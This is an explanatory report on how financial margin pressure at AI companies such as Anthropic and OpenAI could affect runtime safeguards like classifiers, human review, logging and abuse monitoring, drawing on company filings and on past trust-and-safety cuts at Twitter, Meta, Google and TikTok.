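# What margin pressure does to runtime safeguards and monitoring of deployed AI models

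## What are runtime safeguards, and who pays for them?

Runtime safeguards are protections that operate while people are using an artificial intelligence (AI) model, unlike the training and testing a company does before release. There are four main kinds. Classifiers automatically label requests or responses as acceptable or suspicious. In human review, people read flagged conversations and decide what to do about them. Logging means storing requests, responses and account data for a set period so that someone can examine them later. In abuse monitoring, investigators look for patterns of misuse across conversations and accounts, usually after the misuse has happened.

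All of these safeguards cost money, and some also reduce sales. Social media companies had a similar expense in content moderation, and some cut it. Their record is the closest precedent for what AI companies might do with their safeguards under financial pressure.

A company deploys a trained AI model when it makes the model available to users, either in an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API) that lets other businesses build the model into their products. Running the model to answer a user's request is called inference, and every request uses computing power, or compute. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, which for AI is mostly inference compute. A company that sells $100 of service and spends $60 delivering it has a gross margin of 40%. Margin pressure from investors, competitors or scarce compute pushes a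 company to lower the cost of each unit of service or raise the revenue from it.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described its safeguards in several public documents. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work into four stages: pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from data; post-training, in which it learns to give helpful answers; evaluations before deployment; and monitoring after deployment. Runtime safeguards belong to the last stage. Because these documents are OpenAI's own account, they are better evidence of which safeguards it has set up than of how well they work.

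### The path of a request

When a user sends ChatGPT a question and a photograph, the first safeguard is input screening. OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts and uploads, including an internal version of its moderation API, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. If the tools detect a problem, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding.

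Screening combines several techniques. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it finds only images that someone has already catalogued. A classifier can also detect new images that resemble known ones. OpenAI uses both to screen for child sexual abuse material, with a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn.

If the request passes, the model responds. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering factual and historical questions about it. Such a refusal comes from training, so it is not strictly a runtime safeguard. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent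 but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

Output screening provides a second chance to stop that answer. OpenAI automatically blocks responses that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. The company said in the same document that some content had still got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

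The provider then logs the exchange, unless the customer has a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not keep requests and responses. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has said, in its privacy policy and elsewhere, that it uses personal data such as prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

Suspicious conversations and accounts are also flagged for a person to review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of this step. Trained reviewers assess the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case as low risk, pass it on for more detailed review, or find a violation. When they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.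 For lesser violations, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access, and limits on sharing content.

In a small number of cases, reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, and OpenAI opens a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If the conversations show an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

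In the last step, investigators compare accounts, sometimes weeks or months later. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI says it has disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

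### What each safeguard catches

Of the four safeguards, only classifiers can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it, and only they can cover every request. But they can misjudge intent, since the same sentence about a weapon may come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack. OpenAI concedes that automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. A classifier that looks at one message at a time can also miss risks that become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations.

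Human reviewers supply the missing judgement. They can reread a conversation, notice that what began as a joke has become a plan, and decide whether the case calls for a warning, a ban or a call to the police. They are far too slow to check each answer before the user sees it, so they nearly always act after the model has replied.

A company that learns of misuse late needs stored logs to find out what happened and who else was doing the same thing. Logging does not detect misuse by itself, but it is useful when nobody recognised the misuse at the time, whether because it was a new kind of fraud, a classifier was faulty, or the account looked ordinary until the police asked about it.

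Abuse monitoring finds misuse that is visible only when requests are viewed together. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 disclosures, a small set of accounts, probably from China, asked for information about US persons, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, and sought guidance on face-swapping software. They also generated English-language emails to state-level officials or policy analysts. Viewed together across the linked accounts, the requests looked like an operation. But many innocent people make each of these requests, so there would have been little reason for a classifier that checks requests one at a time to block any of them.

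Human review also depends on classifiers, because nobody can read all the traffic of a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI states that, in its work against child sexual exploitation, internal experts review cases only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Users can also report cases, but a person who is misusing a chatbot in private is unlikely to report the conversation. A company that set its classifiers to flag less would therefore give its reviewers less to review, even if it kept the team the same size.

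Investigators in turn need logs, since they cannot compare accounts whose records no longer exist. Classifiers also depend on reviewers. An older OpenAI document, written for the release of GPT-4, gave the company's reviewers the job of checking that classifiers were blocking the right content. Without that check, a classifier could start missing new forms of abuse or blocking harmless content, and the company might not notice.

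In an account of its content moderation for 2024, OpenAI said it uses a classifier and then human review to handle child sexual abuse imagery. When the classifier identifies a likely image, the company removes it temporarily and a moderator looks at it. If the moderator judges the image illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that receives such reports. If the image does not meet the legal standard, OpenAI assesses it under its own usage policies.

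### Four kinds of cost

**Compute per request.** A classifier is a model, so running it takes computing power. The usual measure is compute overhead, which is the extra computation a safeguard needs as a percentage of what the service needs without it. The financial burden also depends on the service's price. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, currently charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for the more powerful Claude Fable 5.1, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*. If screening a million tokens cost 10 cents (an invented figure), it would take 5% of the price of Sonnet 5.5 and 1% of the price of Fable 5.1.

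The **staff** who write and enforce rules against harmful use work in what the industry calls "trust and safety" teams. These teams include reviewers, investigators, policy writers and people who handle appeals. Reviewers also bring expenses beyond their pay. OpenAI limits their access to user information, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality, and someone has to build and run those controls.

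Storage costs depend on how much data a company keeps and for how long. Legal exposure is harder to price. A company that keeps conversations has to secure them, and a court or regulator may demand them, but without any records it may be unable to show that it acted responsibly when something went wrong. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a formal order to provide information, about its "consumer protection, data protection, and privacy practices". Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, found the disclosure in the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. National laws also add compliance work. OpenAI's transparency page, for example, has separate entries for the online safety laws of the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil.

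**Lost sales.** A safeguard can reduce revenue in several ways. It can produce false positives, wrongly flagging or blocking harmless requests or users, and a customer who meets too many of them may move to a competitor. It can also delay responses. OpenAI has used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, which take longer to answer. In October 2025 it said it would send many of them to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, so that users would get a helpful response more quickly. The company presented the change as an improvement in care, and a quick answer may well be better care for a person in distress, but the change also shows that a slower safeguard makes the product worse to use.

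AI providers can lose whole contracts over privacy objections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. He also lists unpopular earlier models, a strong rival from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, so the share due to retention is unknown. Customers who object to retention have alternatives. Sacra notes that US providers such as Fireworks offer zero data retention with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

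Enforcement removes paying customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers revenue recorded before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts. It measures revenue exposed to enforcement and is not a forecast of lost revenue. The company warned that some users could get round its safeguards or return through replacement accounts, and that the estimate may change as monitoring uncovers activity it had missed. It strengthened detection and enforcement in August and September 2026 and told investors that the effort could reduce revenue growth.

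### Which costs grow with traffic

By the nature of the work, the costs divide roughly as follows.

| Cost | Part that grows with traffic | Part that is largely fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running classifiers on requests and responses | Building and retraining the classifiers |
| Staff | Reviewing flags, handling appeals | Writing policy, investigating networks of accounts |
| Storage and legal exposure | Keeping logs, answering demands for data | Secure systems, legal advice, compliance in each country |
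| Lost sales | False positives, delays, bans | None, though one retention rule can lose a large contract |

An investigations team is a fixed cost only in the sense that nothing forces a company to enlarge it when traffic grows. If traffic doubles and the budget stays level, each investigator covers twice as many accounts. Review teams fall between fixed and variable costs, because their workload rises with the number of flags but their cost rises only if the company hires.

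The same classifier can cost almost nothing to run in one quarter and a lot in the next, depending on whether the company has idle chips. Strauss and O'Reilly explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that Anthropic usually signs its contracts for computing power a year to a year and a half in advance, which leaves it little room to change its bill in the short run. They compare this to an airline that leases aircraft and pays for them whether or not the seats are full. While chips are idle, running a classifier on them adds little to the bill. Once they are fully used, screening either takes up capacity that could have served paying customers or forces the company to buy more at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

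### Where the cost appears in the accounts

Two categories of company spending matter for safeguards. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering what the company sells. Operating expense, as used here, covers the rest of running the business, such as research, marketing and administration. Both lower operating profit, but only cost of revenue lowers gross margin.

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and spends $50 million on inference, $30 million on research and administration, and $5 million on safeguards. Its gross margin is 45% if it records the safeguards as cost of revenue and 50% if it records them as an operating expense. Operating profit is $15 million either way. An investor who judges the company by its gross margin would see an improvement from cutting safeguards only if they were recorded as cost of revenue.

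Spending on safeguards could plausibly count as either a cost of delivering the service or research. Running a classifier on every request looks like a delivery cost, while the salary of the engineer who designed it looks like research. A reviewer's salary could be either, depending on how the company defines its categories.

The leading companies' accounts are also hard to compare. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, list cost of revenue. About 81% of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic reports a broader expense, compute and infrastructure, of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Sacra points out that this includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so it does not establish a gross margin. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing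 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third estimated to have gone on serving customers. These totals cover far more than safeguards, so dividing them by traffic would not give the cost of screening a request or reviewing a flag.

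## How strong is the pressure to make inference profitable?

Of the two AI companies with the fullest public figures, Anthropic was profitable on its own adjusted measure by the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and from an amendment of November 2. OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors.

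### Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists its largest costs in that period: $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, and $3.15 billion for personnel. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. It also reports an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, which excludes employees' pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions.

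The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about nine-tenths of it, $72.4 billion, is an accounting loss unrelated to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same period.

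*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion and the adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. These figures come from the November amendment and replace early reports of $16.8 billion and 11%, which Mowshowitz credits to Bloomberg. Under standard accounting, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

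Parekh calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when spending was about $9.9 billion, according to the Chinese business site 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it now uses. The October filing left the total blank, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so the widely repeated figure of roughly $800 billion came from outsiders adding up the individual contracts. The amended filing puts the total at $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Before the amendment, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) listed seven contracts worth $630 billion and reported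 that Anthropic could not cancel contracts making up 70% of that value. Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave, because usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue and much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment.

If sales fell short of these plans, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips, so it would have to look for savings in costs it can still change. Staff is the largest such cost that affects safeguards. Reviewers and investigators would then be more likely to be cut than classifiers, which could run on idle chips. This is an inference from the contracts, and Anthropic has announced no such plan.

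### OpenAI and the smaller providers

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relays the Wall Street Journal. With stock compensation included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

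| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.2bn profit | $2.5bn profit | $10.1bn loss | $10.9bn loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to another report on the same site, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This difference is far too small to explain the gap between a 15% profit and a 109% loss.

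Much less is known about the companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these hosts are private, and private companies in the United States generally do not have to publish their accounts, so any claim about the hosts' margins is partly guesswork.

### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders have little control over the company, but they can sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and keep employees paid partly in shares.

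Investors expect high margins. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated before the public filing that Anthropic needed gross margins of 40% to 50% to justify a valuation of $965 billion. It put the company's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, and calculated that its fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if the margin were below 35%. These figures come from one firm's model, but reports before the listing gave a target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so many buyers were probably counting on even better results than PitchBook assumed. PitchBook also expects investors to use Anthropic's gross margin as the benchmark when OpenAI sells shares.

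Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety because it wants to look like a normal company.

Investors also have reasons to want safeguards. According to Morningstar, a serious failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. Anthropic has another reason, since many of its employees joined because of its safety mission. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in its filing that some may leave if they feel it is not living up to its values.

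### Competitors' prices

Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. OpenAI also cut prices to win business customers. Parekh expects OpenAI to keep using Anthropic's margins, which are now public, to judge how far it can undercut its rival.

Customers are adding to this pressure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies realizing how much they were spending on Claude. It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% of respondents said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

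Open-weight models make price competition harder to avoid. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) counts them among Anthropic's main competitors, alongside OpenAI and large technology companies such as Google. Hosts of the same open-weight model offer much the same quality, so they have to compete on price, speed and terms. They also do not have to recover the cost of training the model. Each safeguard a host adds raises its costs above those of a rival without it.

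For Anthropic and OpenAI, the larger danger is losing a customer over a safeguard. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them objected to having its data stored, or to classifiers that blocked its staff's work, Anthropic would have a much stronger motive to make an exception than it would for a small customer. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Strauss and O'Reilly note, and these companies also compete with Anthropic for users.

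### Free users

Answering a request from a free user costs money, and screening it adds to the cost. This matters most to OpenAI, which has more than 100 million paying users but many more who use ChatGPT for free. Most of Anthropic's large customers, by contrast, are businesses.

OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it said they were on track to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That was around 2% of the company's total revenue, which was then running at about $50 billion a year.

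As an illustration with invented numbers, if 500 million people used a free service and screening their conversations cost one cent per person per month, the bill would be $60 million a year, or 6% of that advertising revenue. A company looking for savings might be tempted to screen free traffic less thoroughly. In its published policy, however, OpenAI promises stronger protections for logged-out users, who bring in hardly any money.

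Advertising may change the incentive because it earns a company some revenue from each extra free conversation. It also gives the company a reason to prefer longer conversations, and OpenAI has said that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in them.

### Scarce chips

Deutscher reports that Anthropic bought its $5 billion of short-term compute because demand was higher than it had expected. According to Franzen, Anthropic has at times asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to supply. When capacity is that short, the cost of a safeguard is the sales it displaces, which can be far more than the price of the chips it runs on.

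By Downing's figures, Anthropic spent under $3 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, or more than five dollars for each dollar of that compute. If Anthropic had no spare chips and had to turn customers away, a rough estimate is that each dollar of compute used for screening could have cost it several dollars in sales.

That range is an upper estimate, for two reasons. Some customers pay a fixed subscription, so serving them more requests brings in no extra revenue. Anthropic could also take the chips from research, which uses more of them than serving customers does. But research, sales and safeguards all compete for scarce chips, and a company that cares most about building the next model may be no more willing to give up research chips than to turn away customers.

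The shortage may not last. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes into use. Classifiers would then be cheaper to run, but the company would also have much larger fixed costs.

### Does anyone need to cut?

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, before it sold any shares to the public, so it does not need the money from higher margins. It made enforcement stricter in August and September, warning that this could slow revenue growth, in the same quarter that its adjusted margin fell by four percentage points. This is one case, based on the company's own account, but it is evidence against the idea that a falling margin leads directly to weaker safeguards.

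Growth is a more likely problem for a company in this position. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times its first-quarter revenue. Traffic and revenue do not grow at exactly the same rate, but if flagged conversations grew as fast as revenue, a team of 100 reviewers would have had to grow to 360 within six months to give each case the same attention. A company that hired 100 more reviewers could truthfully say it had doubled its review team, but each reviewer would have nearly twice as many cases as before.

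OpenAI needs money, but cutting safeguards would save it little. If it spent $200 million a quarter on them (an invented figure), abolishing them all would have improved its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter from −109% to −107%. Executives trying to close a gap of that size would be more likely to look at compute, prices and new sources of revenue. Those efforts could still weaken safeguards, for example if the company moved chips from screening to serving paying customers or loosened a rule that was putting off a large buyer.

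Small hosts can least afford safeguards. For example, a host with $20 million in annual revenue and a 5% operating margin would make $1 million in profit, and four trust and safety employees at $250,000 each would use up all of it. Such a company may never have built much monitoring, so there would be no cuts to observe.

### The missing figure

No AI company appears to disclose what its runtime safeguards cost. Franzen's list of the main expenses in Anthropic's filing has no separate line for them. Classifiers probably fall under computing and infrastructure, and reviewers under personnel if they are employees. Anthropic does estimate its revenue from customers who broke its rules, but the estimate leaves out the cost of finding those customers.

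Without a figure for safeguard spending, outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping up with traffic or compare it across companies. They might not notice even a large cut. If Anthropic had spent $100 million on safeguards in the third quarter (again an invented figure), that would have been less than 0.6% of its $17.5 billion of operating expenses. Halving that spending would have raised its operating margin by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the margin moves from one quarter to the next.

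Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other AI companies preparing to go public. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more information about Anthropic's operating metrics and its dealings with the companies that finance it and sell it computing power. If later filings follow the same pattern, spending on safeguards will stay hidden in them too.

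Lower total spending on safeguards could mean that a company had found a way to run an equally good classifier for half the price, or that it had stopped screening half its traffic. To tell which, an outsider would also need to know what share of requests the company screens, how many flags its reviewers examine, and how much harmful use goes undetected.

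## What did social media platforms cut to save money?

Outsiders know more about safety cuts at social media companies than about what AI companies spend on safeguards, partly because regulators in Australia and the European Union have made X (formerly Twitter) report its staffing. In 2022 and 2023, company-wide layoffs shrank safety teams at Twitter, Meta and Google. From 2025, Meta and TikTok reorganised moderation itself, giving more of the work to AI. TikTok also moved some moderation work to other offices and to contractors.

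### Twitter, 2022 to 2024

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, including almost $13 billion of debt that cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reports that Musk said the company was at risk of bankruptcy and was losing $4 million a day in early November. Over a year, that loss would roughly equal the interest.

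On November 4, Twitter laid off about 3,700 employees, roughly half its staff. The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* describes the layoffs as a cost-cutting measure. At first, safety staff were cut less than most. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said the layoffs had affected 15% of his organisation and that front-line moderators had been affected least (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts*).

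The following weekend, Twitter dropped thousands of contractors, some of whom said they had received no warning. Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer put the number at roughly 4,400 out of 5,500, according to Fortune (2022). Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, put it at more than 3,000. Twitter confirmed neither figure. Contractors did many other jobs, but Roberts said almost all moderators were contractors. One of those who left, the data scientist Melissa Ingle, had written algorithms to find political misinformation in countries including the United States, Brazil and Japan. Roth had also resigned, and by the end of the month he was warning that Twitter no longer had enough staff for safety work (The Express Tribune, *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk*, 2022).

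In January 2023, Twitter cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore. Wagner's sources said the company had also cut workers on the teams handling misinformation policy, global appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed some cuts but denied they had targeted all of these areas. She said Twitter had added staff to its appeals department and removed roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them. She also told Reuters that nobody on the teams doing daily moderation was cut in this round. By then, about 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had left.

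X later had to give Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, a breakdown of its staffing by function. The regulator published the breakdown with *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. The figures compare staffing with the level when Musk took over.

| Staff at X | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, worldwide | About a third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
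| Public policy staff | Almost 80% |
| Moderators X employed directly | More than half |
| Moderators on contract | 12% |

The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with Newton's estimate that Twitter cut four-fifths of its contractors. Newton counted contractors of every kind, so many of those cut may not have been moderators. Twitter may also have replaced some of the moderators it dropped. Although X supplied the regulator's figures itself, it did so in response to a legal demand, so they are better evidence than Newton's estimate, which the company never confirmed.

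The cuts continued after that. X's March 2024 transparency report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than in October 2023. They covered 7 EU languages, down from 11, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024).

### Meta and Google, 2022 to 2023

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut 21,000 jobs in this period. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* says the layoffs affected safety work disproportionately. It counts more than 40,000 layoffs across Meta, X and Google, but that total covers jobs of every kind, so it greatly overstates the number of safety jobs lost.

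A few specific cuts are known. Meta abandoned a tool that would have let fact-checkers such as Reuters and the Associated Press add comments at the top of questionable articles on Facebook. Engineers had spent half a year building it and were ready to launch, according to AllSides' *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023). Meta's main moderation subcontractor in Africa said in January 2023 that it was cutting 200 employees. Google's parent, Alphabet, reportedly shrank Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools and tracks threats to open societies, by at least a third. Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023) reports both cuts. At about the same time, Amazon's streaming service Twitch laid off some trust and safety staff and Microsoft cut a team working on ethical AI, according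 to ABC17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’*.

Companies also dropped some of their rules, so they no longer had to pay anyone to enforce them. The Shorenstein Center counted 17 policies against hate speech, harassment and misinformation that Meta, X and YouTube removed between November 2022 and November 2023.

Facebook had reduced human review even earlier, without announcing a layoff. In March 2020, when the pandemic left it short of moderators, it warned users that nobody would look at some of the content they reported. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that Facebook was still not fully reviewing user reports three years later, long after the emergency that had justified the change.

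### Meta, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. It also stopped looking for violations that users hadn't reported, except for illegal content and the most severe harms, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud.

A few months later, Meta began to automate the reviews that assess a new feature's risks before launch. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or the team asks for their advice. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*,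 which draws on internal documents, reported in 2025 that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

These reviews happen before release, so they are not runtime safeguards. But they delayed launches, and Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

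In March 2026, Meta said it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation vendors "over the next few years" (Meta (2026)). These vendors include the consultancy Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. It said people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

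Meta then laid off about 10% of its workforce in May. It had planned a second round for November as part of a project to shrink many teams by up to 60% and have AI do much of their work. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes a Reuters report that Meta called off the second round the night before the first began, with employees in open revolt. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) attributes the cancellation to AI agents performing worse than Meta had hoped.

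Meta went on to automate moderation much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Four people familiar with the plan said it could save the company billions of dollars a year, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. That summary dates the halfway point to 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. The later date fits better with a plan Meta announced only in March.

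Workers at contracting firms whose contracts Meta did not renew would lose work first, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Moving half of review requests to AI could replace fewer than half of the moderators, because AI probably takes over the easier requests first and the remaining half could need well over half of the original staff time.

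### TikTok, 2025 to 2026

TikTok cut a smaller share of its workforce. In February 2025, it laid off dozens of moderators from a trust and safety team of 40,000, according to the OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025). Even 100 layoffs would have been 0.25% of that team.

In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred trust and safety jobs in the United Kingdom at risk. It planned to use more AI and move the employees' work to other European offices and outside contractors, according to The Express Tribune's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025). Two months earlier, TikTok had promised 500 new jobs in the country, so the plan was not part of a general withdrawal from the UK.

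TikTok made another round of layoffs in July 2026, affecting trust and safety staff in Singapore and workers in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) also cites a Bloomberg report of about 300 job losses in Dublin. TikTok said it was centralising parts of the workforce in "key operating hubs". It did not say how many people had lost their jobs in Singapore or attribute the layoffs to AI.

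### Which work went first?

Staff who did not handle a daily queue of posts were the most exposed to cuts. At X, the number of public policy staff and safety engineers fell by about 80%, far more than trust and safety staff as a whole. Alphabet shrank Jigsaw, and Meta dropped a finished fact-checking tool. Irwin's remark about "volume" suggests that these cuts were easier to make because their effects were harder to see. Unreviewed posts pile up within days if a company loses half its moderators, but there may be no visible backlog if it loses the people who study new forms of abuse or write the rules for them.

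It is less clear that contractors always go first. They did at Meta in 2026, when the company could shrink its moderation workforce by letting contracts lapse. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta had also ended a contract that February, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan workers jobless, although they labelled data and did not moderate posts. At Twitter, the first layoffs hit employees, and X's figures show a much steeper fall among directly employed moderators than among contracted ones. TikTok's British plan gave contractors more work. Contractors are easy to drop but may also be a cheap replacement for employees, so their number can rise or fall when a company wants to save money.

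X stopped covering four smaller EU languages in under six months, but that is only one company. Meta says its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. If these systems work well, they could improve coverage in places where hiring moderators had never seemed worth the cost.

Outside researchers also lost access to data. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook. The European Commission's proceedings against X cover how it provides data to researchers. Saving money is a weaker explanation here, since Twitter was trying to earn revenue by charging for its data, and both companies had reason to dislike the unflattering findings outsiders published.

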